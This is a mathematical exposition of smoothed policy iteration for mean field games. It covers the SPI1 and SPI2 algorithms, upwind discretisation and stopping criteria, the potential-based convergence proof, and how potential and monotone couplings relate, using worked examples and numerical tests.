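In the example with two moves, the recovered policy sends half the agents to the right at the first move. At the second move, everyone at position 1 got there under policy A, so all of them step again, while everyone at 0 stays. Half the population finishes at 0 and half at 2, as in the average of the outcomes. For games with finitely many states, Magnino and colleagues write the same operation as a weighted average of policies, in which each policy $q_i$ counts at a state in proportion to the density $m^{q_i}$ it puts there:

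$$\bar q(a|x)=\frac{\sum_i m^{q_i}(x)\,q_i(a|x)}{\sum_i m^{q_i}(x)} .$$

SPI2 needs more storage than SPI1 because it keeps an averaged density and an averaged flow, while SPI1 keeps only a policy. Both solve one forward and one backward equation per round.

### The work in a round

Each round of smoothed policy iteration solves two linear equations, while the backward equation in fictitious play is nonlinear. If Newton's method needs five linear solves for that equation, a round of fictitious play requires about six linear solves, compared with two for SPI1 or SPI2. Smoothed policy iteration is then faster if it takes fewer than three times as many rounds as fictitious play.

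This saving largely disappears in games with finitely many states, actions and periods. There, backward induction finds an exact best response in a single pass from the last period to the first, choosing the best action at each state. That pass takes about as much work as evaluating a policy and updating it greedily, so fictitious play needs no inner loop.

### The algorithm on a grid

To run the algorithm on a computer, Tang and Song follow the finite-difference approach of Cacace and colleagues. In one dimension, let the grid points be a distance $h$ apart. An agent with control $q$ moves at velocity $-q$, so a positive $q$ carries the agent left, and the remaining cost then depends on the value function at the left-hand neighbour. The scheme accordingly uses the difference between $u$ at a point and $u$ at the neighbour toward which the agent is moving. This is an upwind difference. It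 amounts to replacing the agent's continuous path with random jumps between neighbouring points, at rates

$$\frac{\sigma}{h^2}+\frac{\max(q,0)}{h}\ \text{ to the left},\qquad \frac{\sigma}{h^2}+\frac{\max(-q,0)}{h}\ \text{ to the right}.$$

The rates are never negative, so the scheme cannot produce negative densities. A central difference could give a negative rate when $q$ is large compared with $\sigma/h$.

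Let $A_k$ be the matrix for which $-A_k u$ is the average rate of change of $u$ along these jumps during time step $k$. With implicit steps of length $\Delta t$, the backward and forward equations become

$$(I+\Delta t\,A_k)\,u_k = u_{k+1}+\Delta t\,c_k,\qquad (I+\Delta t\,A_k^{\top})\,m_{k+1}=m_k,$$

where $c_k$ collects the effort and crowd costs. The forward matrix is the exact transpose of the backward one. Multiplying the backward equation by $m_{k+1}$ and adding over all $N$ time steps gives

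$$m_0\cdot u_0 = m_N\cdot u_N+\Delta t\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} m_{k+1}\cdot c_k .$$

The left-hand side is the average cost given by the value function, and the right-hand side is the cost the population incurs as it moves. They agree up to rounding error on every grid, however coarse. If the forward equation were discretised separately, they would agree only approximately, and the value function would correspond to a slightly different population from the one computed. The convergence proof uses the continuous form of this identity, which comes from integration by parts.

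On a grid, the averaged density in SPI2 matches the recovered policy exactly only if the program averages leftward and rightward flows separately, because the upwind rates are linear in the leftward and rightward parts of $q$ but not in $q$ itself.

### When to stop

Tang and Song stop when the policy changes by less than a chosen tolerance from one round to the next. This is a weak test of convergence, because step 4 of SPI1 makes the changes small whether or not the policies approach an equilibrium. Rearranging that step gives

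$$\bar q^{(n+1)}-\bar q^{(n)}=\zeta_n\big(q^{(n+1)}-\bar q^{(n)}\big),$$

and since both policies on the right respect the speed cap, the change is at most $2R\zeta_n=4R/(n+2)$. Tang and Song prove a bound of the form $C/n$ without assuming that the coupling is potential or monotone. The Cournot paper proves the same bound for changes in the greedy policy, the distribution and the value function, so watching one of those instead would not help.

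In a variant of the planar displacement game, the algorithm can pass the test while far from equilibrium. The cost is $\tfrac12|x|^2+2\,x\cdot Ja-2\,x\cdot a$, where the last term rewards moving with the crowd, and displacements are limited to length 1. The coupling is neither potential nor monotone, and the only equilibrium is at 0. The best response always points 45 degrees away from the current mean. From any other starting point, the averaged mean approaches a circle of radius 0.71 and moves around it forever, turning by about $2/n$ radians in round $n$. After 1,000 rounds the average changes by only 0.0014 per round, but it is still 0.71 from the equilibrium. With a tolerance of 0.002, the algorithm would have stopped by then and reported success.

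A better measure is the gap between the greedy policy and the averaged one, $q^{(n+1)}-\bar q^{(n)}$. It is zero only at an equilibrium, where the greedy update leaves the averaged policy unchanged. It needs no extra computation, since it is the change in the policy divided by $\zeta_n$. In the example, the gap is 0.71 after 1,000 rounds and does not shrink. The Cournot paper's convergence proof uses the same quantity, squared and averaged over the population, so gaps count less in places that few agents visit.

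Exploitability takes more computation but is easier to interpret because it is measured in units of cost. The evaluation step already gives the cost of the current policy, $\int u^{(n)}(0,x)\,m_0(x)\,dx$. The exploitability is this cost minus the corresponding integral for the best response, which requires one nonlinear solve. A program could do this solve every fifty rounds, say, and again before it stops. In the example, the exploitability is 0.75. When effort costs $|q|^2/2$ and the speed cap does not bind, the exploitability is at most $T/2$ times the square of the largest gap, because at each moment a deviating agent can lower its cost at a rate of at most half the squared gap at its current position.

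### Other algorithms with the same name

Magnino and colleagues use the name smooth policy iteration for a method that averages only the distribution. In round $k$, it computes the distribution that the greedy policy generates and mixes it into a running average, with either a constant weight or a weight of $1/(k+1)$. It then evaluates the newest greedy policy against the averaged distribution.

| Algorithm | What it averages | Policy it evaluates | Distribution in the evaluation |
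|---|---|---|---|
| SPI1 (Tang and Song) | Greedy policies | The averaged policy | The one the averaged policy generates |
| SPI2 (Tang and Song) | Distributions and flows | Averaged flow divided by averaged density | The averaged one, which this policy generates |
| SPI in *Learning equilibria in Cournot mean field games of controls* | Greedy policies | The averaged policy | The one the averaged policy generates, with the price recomputed |
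| Smooth policy iteration in Magnino and colleagues | Distributions | The newest greedy policy | The averaged one, which this policy need not generate |

The difference also affects the result, because the version of Magnino and colleagues returns its last greedy policy, which chooses a single action in each state. In the one-move beach game from the first section, the equilibrium requires 19 in 30 of the visitors at positions 2 and 4 to step toward the bar. The averaged distribution can approach the equilibrium distribution, but every deterministic best response to a distribution near equilibrium has an exploitability of at least 0.19. Obtaining an equilibrium policy from such a run would also require averaging the greedy policies, weighting each by the density it generates.

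## Why does the smoothed iteration converge?

Smoothed policy iteration converges because each round lowers the total cost, defined below, apart from errors whose sum is finite. The decrease is proportional to the squared gap between the greedy policy and the averaged one. The total cost is bounded below, so this gap must shrink to zero, and a policy with no gap is an equilibrium policy.

### The theorem

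Tang and Song prove convergence of SPI1 in their Theorem 3.5, which rests on five assumptions:

- Noise affects the agents' movements ($\sigma>0$), and the initial density is smooth and positive everywhere.
- The cost of control is strongly convex. The second derivative of $L$ in the speed lies between $1/\bar C$ and $\bar C$ for some constant $\bar C$, and $L$ varies smoothly with position.
- The couplings are Lipschitz, so a small displacement of the crowd changes the cost at each place, and the slope of that cost, only slightly.
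- The couplings derive from a potential, which means that $f$ and $g$ are the derivatives of two functions $F$ and $G$ of the distribution.
- The speed cap $R$ is large enough.

Under these assumptions, the sequence $(u^{(n)},m^{(n)})$ has at least one limit point, meaning a pair to which some subsequence converges, and every limit point is an equilibrium. If the couplings are also monotone, the game has only one equilibrium and the whole sequence converges to it. Both results hold for any starting policy and do not require the weak coupling or short horizon on which the convergence rates of plain policy iteration depend.

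Without monotonicity, the iterates might keep moving along a continuous family of equilibria. They cannot keep jumping between separate equilibria, because successive iterates get closer and closer together. So if the equilibria are isolated, the sequence converges to one of them.

### Small steps

The proof begins with bounds that are the same in every round. All the averaged policies stay within the cap $R$, so the coefficients of the linear equation for $u^{(n)}$ stay within fixed limits. Because noise smooths the solutions of such equations, standard estimates bound the slope of $u^{(n)}$, and how abruptly that slope can vary, by constants that depend only on the game and $R$. Similar bounds hold for the greedy policy, because strong convexity ensures that the best action changes at most in proportion to the change in $\nabla u^{(n)}$.

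Consecutive rounds must therefore be close. The averaged policy moves by at most $4R/(n+2)$. This changes the distribution, then the crowd costs, the value function and the next greedy policy, each by at most $C/n$, where the constant $C$ does not depend on $n$ and may differ from one formula to the next. In the one-move beach game, the last bound fails because the best action can jump at the greedy update.

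### The total cost

The quantity that falls is

$$\mathcal J(q)=\int_0^T\!\!\int L(x,q)\,m^q\,dx\,dt+\int_0^T F[m^q(t)]\,dt+G[m^q(T)],$$

where $m^q$ is the distribution that $q$ generates. That $f$ is the derivative of $F$ means that, for two nearby distributions $m$ and $m'$,

$$F[m']-F[m]\approx\int f[m](x)\,(m'-m)(x)\,dx .$$

If a small share $s$ of the population moves from place $y$ to place $x$, each mover's crowd cost changes by $f[m](x)-f[m](y)$. The total $F$ therefore changes by about $s\,(f[m](x)-f[m](y))$, which is the movers' combined change in crowd cost.

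$\mathcal J$ generally differs from the population's average cost. In the displacement game, where an agent pays $\tfrac12x^2+\theta xa$, the potential is $G=\theta a^2/2$. If everyone chooses the same displacement $a$, then $\mathcal J=\tfrac12(1+\theta)a^2$, while the average cost is $\tfrac12a^2+\theta a^2$. They differ because the average cost includes the interaction between each pair of agents twice, while $\mathcal J$ includes it once.

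An equilibrium is a stationary point of $\mathcal J$, but not necessarily a minimum. With $\theta=-2$ and displacements capped at 5, the total cost is $-a^2/2$, which is highest at the equilibrium $a=0$ and lowest at the equilibria $\pm5$, yet the iteration stays at 0 if it starts exactly there.

### What one round does to the total cost

In plain policy iteration, an improvement against the old crowd can become a loss once everybody adopts it. The potential and the small weight $\zeta_n=2/(n+2)$ together limit this damage. As before, let $J(q;m)$ be the expected cost of one agent who follows $q$ while the crowd has distribution $m$. Since $f$ and $g$ are the derivatives of $F$ and $G$,

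$$\mathcal J(\bar q^{(n+1)})-\mathcal J(\bar q^{(n)})\le J(\bar q^{(n+1)};m^{(n)})-J(\bar q^{(n)};m^{(n)})+\frac{C}{n^2}.$$

To first order, the change in total cost equals the change in cost for a single agent who switches policy alone. The error is quadratic in the distance the crowd moves, and that distance is at most $C/n$.

It remains to compute what the single agent saves. Let $A_n(q)=q\cdot\nabla u^{(n)}-L(x,q)$, the quantity that the greedy update maximises. Substituting the policy-evaluation equation into the cost of any other policy $q$ and integrating by parts gives an exact formula:

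$$J(q;m^{(n)})-J(\bar q^{(n)};m^{(n)})=\int_0^T\!\!\int\big[A_n(\bar q^{(n)})-A_n(q)\big]\,m^q\,dx\,dt .$$

At each moment, an agent who follows $q$ saves the amount by which $q$ improves on the old policy, as measured by $A_n$ at the agent's current state.

Now take $q=\bar q^{(n+1)}$, which lies a fraction $\zeta_n$ of the way from the old average to the greedy policy. Since $L$ is convex, $A_n$ is concave, so this step secures at least a fraction $\zeta_n$ of the greedy policy's advantage. Strong convexity makes the full advantage at least $|q^{(n+1)}-\bar q^{(n)}|^2/2\bar C$. Hence

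$$\mathcal J(\bar q^{(n+1)})-\mathcal J(\bar q^{(n)})\le-\frac{a_n}{\bar C(n+2)}+\frac{C}{n^2},\qquad a_n=\int_0^T\!\!\int m^{(n+1)}\,|q^{(n+1)}-\bar q^{(n)}|^2\,dx\,dt .$$

The number $a_n$ is the squared gap between the greedy and the averaged policy, averaged over the population and added up over time.

This form of the argument follows *Learning equilibria in Cournot mean field games of controls*, with the signs reversed because firms there maximise profit. In Tang and Song's proof, the same total appears only as terms that cancel from round to round. They also write the greedy policy as $H_p(x,\nabla u^{(n)})$, which is correct only where the speed cap does not bind. The Cournot paper proves the lower bound on the greedy policy's advantage whether or not the cap binds.

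This calculation only requires the greedy policy to do better than the averaged policy at each point, under the value function of the averaged policy. The greedy policy doesn't have to be a best response, so smoothed policy iteration can drop the inner loop of fictitious play. Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo had earlier proved an inequality of the same form for fictitious play, with the best response in place of the greedy policy.

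In the displacement game, the change in total cost is exactly $-\zeta_na_n+\tfrac12(1+\theta)\zeta_n^2a_n$. The table follows it for $\theta=2$ and an initial mean of 1.

| Round $n$ | Mean | Total cost | Squared gap $a_n$ | Weight $\zeta_n$ | First-order change | Second-order error | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 9 | 1 | −9 | +13.5 | +4.5 |
| 1 | −2 | 6 | 36 | 2/3 | −24 | +24 | 0 |
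| 2 | 2 | 6 | 36 | 1/2 | −18 | +13.5 | −4.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.5 | 9 | 2/5 | −3.6 | +2.16 | −1.44 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 1/3 | −0.12 | +0.06 | −0.06 |

The total cost quadruples in the first round, because a weight of 1 makes the whole population overshoot. It falls only after the weight drops below $2/(1+\theta)$. With $\theta=100$ and no cap on displacements, that would happen in round 100. The theorem guarantees convergence for any coupling strength, but a strong coupling makes the constant $C$ large and can keep the total cost from falling for many rounds.

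### Why the gap closes

Adding up the inequality from round 1 to round $N$ cancels all the intermediate total costs:

$$\frac1{\bar C}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{a_n}{n+2}\le\mathcal J(\bar q^{(1)})-\mathcal J(\bar q^{(N+1)})+C\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac1{n^2}.$$

The last sum never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, and $\mathcal J$ has a lower bound, so $\sum a_n/n$ is finite.

This step needs the potential. Without one, each round still improves the outcome for a single agent facing the current crowd, but the crowd changes between rounds, so the improvements do not add up to a decrease in any one quantity. For example, in the planar game from the previous section, the averaged mean circles the equilibrium forever. The squared gap settles at about 0.5, so $\sum a_n/n$ diverges.

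A finite sum $\sum a_n/n$ does not by itself imply that $a_n\to 0$. For example, if $a_n=1$ when $n$ is a power of 2 and $a_n=0$ otherwise, then $\sum a_n/n=1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=2$, but the gap keeps returning to 1. The bounds on consecutive rounds exclude such spikes because they imply $|a_{n+1}-a_n|\le C/n$, so the gap cannot open and close again within a few rounds.

To see why this is enough, suppose that $a_N>\varepsilon$ in some round $N$. From then on, $a_n$ falls by at most $C/N$ per round, so it stays above $\varepsilon/2$ for at least $\varepsilon N/2C$ rounds. Those rounds together add at least

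$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4C+2\varepsilon}$$

to $\sum a_n/n$. The amount does not depend on $N$, so if $a_n$ exceeded $\varepsilon$ infinitely often, the sum would be infinite. With $C=1$, for instance, a gap of 0.1 in round 1,000 cannot halve before about round 1,050, and in round 1,000,000 it would need some 50,000 rounds. Either way it adds at least 0.0024 to the sum. Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo take this lemma from Monderer and Shapley's work on fictitious play in ordinary games, and prove it by a slightly different route.

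*Learning controls in mean field games* (Meynard, 2026) proves a version of the lemma for any decreasing weights $\zeta_n$ whose sum is infinite and whose squares have a finite sum, such as $(n+1)^{-0.7}$, not only for weights of order $1/n$. The proof treats round $n$ as lasting a time $\zeta_n$. In this rescaled time, the gap changes at a bounded rate and its integral is finite. Since the total time is infinite, the gap must tend to zero. The estimates above also hold with $\zeta_n$ in place of $1/n$, which suggests that SPI1 converges with these weights too.

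### From a closed gap to an equilibrium

Because $a_n$ weights the gap by the density, gaps in places that few agents visit contribute little to it. Those places still matter, because the value of moving somewhere depends on what the policy would do there. In the earlier two-move example, the starting policy is to stay put, and the first greedy update changes the policy only at position 1, where there are no agents. The weighted gap is therefore zero, although an agent could gain 0.8 by walking to position 2.

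This cannot happen if the density is bounded below by a positive constant. Suppose that the initial density is at least $\vartheta>0$ everywhere and that no averaged policy spreads agents apart at a rate above $R_1$ ($|\mathrm{div}\,\bar q^{(n)}|\le R_1$). Then the density never falls below $\vartheta e^{-R_1T}$. The uniform bounds provide such an $R_1$, so if $a_n$ tends to zero, the integral of the unweighted squared gap does too. The gap then converges to zero uniformly, because its slope is bounded and it cannot keep a high peak as that integral shrinks.

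By the uniform bounds, there is a subsequence of rounds along which the averaged policies converge uniformly to some policy $q^*$. Along this subsequence, the distributions converge to the one that $q^*$ generates, and the value functions converge to the value function of $q^*$ against that distribution. Since the gap tends to zero, the greedy update leaves $q^*$ unchanged. By the result in the first section, $q^*$ is then a best response to its own distribution, so the limit is an equilibrium.

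The convergence proof for plain policy iteration lacks this last link, the vanishing gap between one policy and the next.

The limit solves the original game only if the cap $R$ exceeds the equilibrium speeds. These speeds have a bound that depends only on the data of the game, but Tang and Song note that this bound is generally not explicit. They use $R=10{,}000$ in their computations.

The proof first uses monotonicity here, to show that the game has only one equilibrium. Every convergent subsequence of the iterates therefore has the same limit, so the whole sequence converges to that equilibrium.

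The limit argument also works with weaker bounds. In the Cournot game, firms that exhaust their stock leave the market, so the density is zero at zero stock and has no positive lower bound. The greedy and averaged policies still have the same limit wherever the limiting density is positive, which is everywhere except at the boundary. The policies converge only in a weak, averaged sense, but the distributions and the slopes of the value functions converge uniformly, which is enough to pass to the limit.

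### The proof for SPI2

Tang and Song's Theorem 3.9 gives SPI2 the same guarantee under the same assumptions. The proof differs in how it uses convexity. SPI1 averages speeds at a given place, so it needs only the convexity of $L$ in the speed. SPI2 averages densities $m$ and flows $w$, and the private cost in those variables is

$$\int_0^T\!\!\int m\,L\!\left(x,\frac wm\right)dx\,dt .$$

The integrand is jointly convex in $m$ and $w$, so the private cost of an averaged pair is at most the average of the private costs. For example, suppose two equal groups cross at the same place at speed 1 in opposite directions. Each agent's effort cost is $|q|^2/2 = \tfrac12$ per unit of time. Averaging the two groups leaves the density unchanged but gives a net flow of zero, so the recovered policy is to stand still, which has zero effort cost.

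With joint convexity, the change in total cost in round $n$ is at most

$$\zeta_n\big[J(q^{(n+1)};\bar m^{(n)})-J(\bar q^{(n)};\bar m^{(n)})\big]+\frac C{n^2}.$$

The update acts as if a fraction $\zeta_n$ of the population had switched to the greedy policy for the whole period while everyone else kept the old one. The cost-difference formula shows that each agent who switches lowers its cost by at least $a_n/2\bar C$, where $a_n$ now weights the squared gap by the density that the greedy policy generates. The summation lemma and the limit argument then apply as before. Since the greedy and averaged policies have the same limit, so do the distributions they generate.

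### Noise and the potential

This proof needs noise to get the uniform bounds. Without noise, the value function can have kinks, where the policy jumps. Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo met the same difficulty in fictitious play and wrote a separate proof for games without noise. They describe the population by a probability distribution over whole paths and average those distributions. According to *High order Tensor-Train-Based Schemes for High-Dimensional Mean Field Games* (2025), smoothed policy iteration has no convergence proof of its own for games without noise.

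Meynard's result shows that averaging controls does not always need noise. In Meynard's algorithm, agents compute a full best response in each round and average their controls. In a potential game without monotonicity, the gap between the best response and the averaged control tends to zero even when $\sigma=0$. The result also assumes that costs are convex in the agent's position. Meynard averages the control that each agent applies at each moment, whatever the agent's position, so the resulting path is the average of the old and new paths. If the old path passes an obstacle on the left and the new one passes it on the right, the average may run into it. Convexity in position rules out such obstacles. Tang and Song do not need this assumption because SPI1 averages the actions prescribed at each position. Meynard could not remove the assumption in general, even with noise, and leaves open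 whether the learning rule itself requires it.

Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo prove that a coupling with a continuous derivative in the distribution has a potential exactly when that derivative is symmetric. Symmetry means that adding agents at $y$ raises the cost at $x$ by as much as adding them at $x$ raises the cost at $y$. The beach's crowd cost meets this condition because extra visitors affect only the cost at their own spot.

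Two of Tang and Song's numerical tests fail this condition. In both, the crowd cost at $x$ is a constant times the average of $\sin(\pi(x-y))$ over the other agents' positions $y$. Exchanging $x$ and $y$ reverses the sign, so the coupling has no potential and Theorem 3.5 does not apply. The coupling is still monotone, though only with equality, like the quarter-turn coupling in the planar displacement game. Tang and Song report convergence in both tests, but they measure it by the change in the greedy policy from one round to the next, which shrinks whether or not the iteration converges. The tests are therefore weak evidence that the algorithm works without a potential.

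## Which couplings does the guarantee cover?

Tang and Song state in their abstract that the method converges globally for monotone couplings, but throughout the paper they also assume that the coupling has a potential. Neither property implies the other. The proof uses the potential to show that the total cost falls, and monotonicity to rule out a second equilibrium.

### Monotone couplings and uniqueness

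A coupling is monotone, in the sense of Lasry and Lions, if any two distributions $m$ and $m'$ satisfy

$$\int \big(f[m](x)-f[m'](x)\big)\,(m-m')(x)\,dx \ge 0,$$

and the final cost $g$ satisfies the same inequality. Suppose $m$ differs from $m'$ only because a few agents have moved from $y$ to $x$. The inequality then means that their move has not made $x$ cheaper relative to $y$. In the displacement game, where the coupling is $\theta xa$, the integral equals $\theta(a-a')^2$, so the coupling is monotone exactly when $\theta\ge0$.

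The uniqueness proof compares two supposed equilibria. Let $(u_1,m_1)$ and $(u_2,m_2)$ solve the two equations of the game with the same initial distribution, and write $q_i=H_p(x,\nabla u_i)$ for the equilibrium policies. Subtracting one solution from the other gives

$$-\partial_t(u_1-u_2)-\sigma\Delta(u_1-u_2)+H(x,\nabla u_1)-H(x,\nabla u_2)=f[m_1]-f[m_2],$$

$$\partial_t(m_1-m_2)-\sigma\Delta(m_1-m_2)-\mathrm{div}(m_1q_1-m_2q_2)=0.$$

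Now multiply the equation for $u$ by $m_1-m_2$ and the equation for $m$ by $u_1-u_2$, take the difference, and integrate over space and time. Integration by parts cancels the noise terms. The boundary term at time 0 vanishes because the initial distributions agree, and at time $T$ the difference $u_1-u_2$ equals $g[m_1(T)]-g[m_2(T)]$. What remains is

$$\int\big(g[m_1(T)]-g[m_2(T)]\big)(m_1-m_2)(T)\,dx+\int_0^T\!\!\int\big(f[m_1]-f[m_2]\big)(m_1-m_2)\,dx\,dt$$
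$$+\int_0^T\!\!\int\big(m_1D_{12}+m_2D_{21}\big)\,dx\,dt=0,$$

where $D_{12}=H(x,\nabla u_2)-H(x,\nabla u_1)-q_1\cdot(\nabla u_2-\nabla u_1)$ and $D_{21}$ is the same expression with the indices exchanged. Each $D$ measures how far the convex function $H$ lies above one of its tangents, so it cannot be negative. The integral of $m_1D_{12}$ is the extra cost to an agent who follows the policy of equilibrium 1 among the crowd of equilibrium 2, and $m_2D_{21}$ has the reverse meaning.

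If the coupling is monotone, every term is nonnegative, and since the terms sum to zero, each is zero. Strong convexity gives $D_{12} \ge |\nabla u_1-\nabla u_2|^2/2\bar C$, and the density is positive, so $\nabla u_1=\nabla u_2$. The two policies therefore agree, as do the distributions they generate and the value functions.

In this argument, the monotonicity condition can hold with equality because the effort cost is curved. Finite games lack that curvature, and two actions can be equally good. In the beach example, where the crowd cost is $\alpha m(x)$, the coupling terms add up to $\alpha\sum(m_1-m_2)^2$ over all times and places. This sum is zero only if the two crowds are the same, but two different policies may still produce that crowd. Similarly, the uniqueness theorem of Guo and Laurière requires strict monotonicity over joint distributions of states and actions, and it guarantees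 a unique policy only if the best response to the equilibrium flow is unique.

Monotonicity is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. The uncapped displacement game has a single equilibrium for every $\theta$ except $-1$.

### Potential couplings and the loop test

When a few agents move, a potential $F$ changes by the total change in their crowd costs. If the population passes through a series of distributions and returns to the first one, $F$ returns to its original value, so the changes in the movers' crowd costs must sum to zero.

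This can fail in a game where visitors choose between a café, a smoking terrace and a park. A café visitor's cost equals the share of people on the terrace, and everyone else's cost is zero. Everyone starts in the park.

1. Half of the visitors go to the café. The terrace is empty, so their cost does not change.
2. The other half go to the terrace, which is free.
3. The café visitors return to the park. Each saves 1/2, so together they save 1/4.
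4. The terrace visitors return to the park at no cost.

The crowd returns to its starting distribution, but the players who moved are 1/4 better off. A potential would have to fall by 1/4 over each such cycle, which no function of the distribution can do, so this coupling has no potential.

With finitely many states, the test becomes a condition on derivatives. Let $A_{xy}$ be the rate at which the cost at $x$ rises with the share of agents at $y$. A smooth coupling has a potential exactly when, at every distribution, any three states satisfy

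$$A_{xy}+A_{yz}+A_{zx}=A_{yx}+A_{zy}+A_{xz}.$$

This condition requires the interaction to be symmetric on differences of distributions, which are the only changes a population of fixed size can make. The café game fails it, because with the places in the order café, terrace, park, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. Magnino and colleagues use a stricter test, $A_{xy}=A_{yx}$ for every pair, because they require the payoffs themselves to be the derivative of a function. Agents respond only to differences in cost between states, so adding the same amount at every state changes nobody's choice. A coupling can therefore fail the strict test and still have a potential in the sense used here.

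The three-state condition holds automatically when there are only two states. If the park closes, the café's share $s$ determines the terrace's share, and the café costs $1-s$ more than the terrace. This difference is the derivative of $s-s^2/2$, which is therefore a potential. Integrating the cost difference gives a potential in any two-state game in which the crowd affects costs but not transitions. An example of what goes wrong without a potential therefore needs at least three states.

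### Four kinds of coupling

The table gives an example for each combination. The statements about convergence refer to continuous games that meet the theorem's other assumptions.

| | Has a potential | Has no potential |
|---|---|---|
| **Monotone** | Beach bar with a crowding cost; kernel $e^{-0.2(x-y)^2}$. The iterates converge to the only equilibrium. | Rock-paper-scissors; kernel $\sin(\pi(x-y))$. No theorem. |
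| **Not monotone** | Two bars where crowds attract. Every limit point is an equilibrium. | Café, terrace and park. No theorem. |

The beach cost $\alpha m(x)$ is the derivative of $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\sum m(x)^2$. It is monotone because the sum in the definition is $\alpha\sum(m-m')^2$, which is never negative. In the game with two bars, $\alpha$ has the opposite sign. The cost still has a potential, with its sign changed, but the sum becomes negative, which allows several equilibria.

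A kernel $l$ defines a nonlocal coupling $f[m](x)=\int l(x-y)\,m(y)\,dy$, in which each agent at $y$ adds $l(x-y)$ to the cost at $x$. If $l$ is even, agents at $x$ and $y$ impose the same cost on each other, and $\tfrac12\iint l(x-y)\,m(x)\,m(y)\,dx\,dy$ is a potential for $f$. The kernel $e^{-0.2z^2}$ also gives a monotone coupling, because its Fourier transform is positive. In Fourier space, the integral in the definition of monotonicity is therefore a sum of squares with positive weights.

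In the rock-paper-scissors game of Magnino and colleagues, each agent gains from the share of agents it beats and loses from the share that beats it. Whatever one state gains from another, the other loses, so the terms in the monotonicity sum cancel in pairs and the condition holds with equality. The three-state test gives 3 on one side and −3 on the other. The sine kernel is a continuous analogue of this game. If three places are 2/3 apart in a periodic box of length 2, an agent at any of them adds 0.87 to the cost at the next place round the box and subtracts 0.87 from the cost at the one before, which is rock-paper-scissors scaled by 0.87.

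The café coupling is not monotone either. If the whole crowd moves from the terrace to the café, the café's cost falls from 1 to 0, and the sum in the definition is −1. The planar displacement game in which the averaged policy circles the equilibrium forever also has neither property, so smoothed policy iteration can fail for such couplings.

### Tang and Song's one-dimensional tests

Tang and Song ran both versions of their algorithm on three one-dimensional games. Agents move in the interval from −1 to 1 for one unit of time, with effort cost $|q|^2/2$. The grid spacing is 0.01 in space and 0.005 in time. The running cost uses a kernel with weight $\theta=1$, and the final cost uses the same kernel with weight $\eta$. The paper does not state the noise strength for these games.

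| Test | Kernel $l(z)$ | $\eta$ | Private cost of position | Ends of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\sin(\pi z)$ | 0.2 | none | joined |
| 2 | $\sin(\pi z)$ | −0.5 | none | joined |
| 3 | $e^{-0.2z^2}$ | 0.2 | $(x+0.5)^2$ | reflecting |

Tests 1 and 2 start from the density $\tfrac12(1+\cos\pi x)$. The running cost is then $\tfrac12\sin\pi x$, which is lowest at $x=-\tfrac12$, a quarter of the way round the box from the crowd's centre. This lowest-cost point moves with the crowd. The final cost pulls agents the same way in test 1 and the opposite way in test 2, where $\eta$ is negative. The sign of $\eta$ does not affect monotonicity, since the integral in the definition is zero for either sign.

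These two games also start from a density that is zero at $x=\pm1$, whereas the theorem requires a positive lower bound. The zero is probably harmless, unlike the lack of a potential, because noise makes the density positive immediately and the proof for the Cournot game allows a density that vanishes at the boundary.

SPI1 and SPI2 performed indistinguishably when started from $q=0$. Both took longer from $q=10x$, which jumps where the ends of the box join, and their speeds differed, but neither was consistently faster across further starting policies. Tang and Song report only these two methods on these games, so we can't tell from these tests whether plain policy iteration, without the smoothing, would also have converged.

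Test 3 satisfies both the potential and the monotonicity assumptions. It departs from the theorem only in having reflecting ends, where the theorem assumes a periodic box. It is also an easy game, because agents would behave mostly the same if nobody else were there. One agent adds between 0.45 and 1 to the cost at any other place, depending on distance, so for any crowd the crowding cost varies by at most 0.55 across the interval, while the private cost varies by 2.25.

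### Is monotonicity enough on its own?

For fictitious play it is, at least in an idealised form. Perrin and colleagues proved in 2020 that fictitious play converges in monotone finite games when learning runs in continuous time, with no potential. The argument is short. Let $\tau$ be the learning time and $\bar m$ the average distribution so far, which moves toward the distribution $m^{BR}$ of the current best response:

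$$\frac{d\bar m}{d\tau}=\frac1\tau\big(m^{BR}-\bar m\big).$$

Let $\mathcal E$ be the exploitability of the averaged behaviour. Two things change it. The averaged behaviour shifts toward the best response, which lowers $\mathcal E$ at a rate of at least $\mathcal E/\tau$. Meanwhile the crowd's movement changes the costs that both the average agent and the best responder face. The best responder also adjusts its policy, but at an optimum a small adjustment has no first-order effect on cost. Together these give

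$$\frac{d\mathcal E}{d\tau}\le-\frac{\mathcal E}{\tau}-\tau\int_0^T\!\!\int\frac{d f[\bar m]}{d\tau}\,\frac{d\bar m}{d\tau}\,dx\,dt,$$

with a similar term for the final cost. Monotonicity makes the integral at least zero. So $\tau\mathcal E$ never increases, and the exploitability is at most a constant divided by $\tau$.

The argument does not carry over to smoothed policy iteration, because there the population moves toward the distribution of the greedy policy rather than that of a best response. The change in costs still affects $\mathcal E$ through the difference between $\bar m$ and $m^{BR}$, but monotonicity now controls only the difference between $\bar m$ and the greedy distribution. Replacing the best responder with the greedy agent in the definition of $\mathcal E$ does not help. The greedy policy is not optimal, so adjusting it has a first-order effect on its cost, which can have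 either sign.

No one seems to have published a proof that smoothed policy iteration converges under monotonicity alone. *High order Tensor-Train-Based Schemes for High-Dimensional Mean Field Games* likewise describes the known global guarantee, for this algorithm and for fictitious play, as one for potential games with noise. No counterexample is known either. The averaged loop converges in the planar game with the quarter-turn coupling, which is monotone and has no potential, but the greedy policy there is already a best response, so the difficulty does not arise. Rerunning tests 1 and 2, where it does arise, and recording the exploitability would be informative.

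### Local couplings

A local coupling $\tilde f(m(t,x))$ always has a potential, which is the integral of $\tilde f$ from zero to the density at each point, integrated over space. The coupling is monotone if $\tilde f$ is increasing. The uniform bounds that the convergence proof needs are harder to establish. Saito and Nakamura, who study a close relative of fictitious play, call bounding the slope of the value function a major obstacle for local couplings.

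Tang and Song extend their theorem to local running costs in a remark, without writing out the proof. They require a final cost that does not depend on the crowd, and growth limits with an exponent $\varkappa>1$. One of two conditions must hold:

- The cost increases at a controlled rate, with $\tilde f'(m)$ between $C^{-1}m^{\varkappa-1}$ and $C(m^{\varkappa-1}+1)$. The game then has exactly one equilibrium.
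- The cost has any slope, but its size is at most $C(m^{\varkappa}+1)$. The game then has at least one equilibrium.

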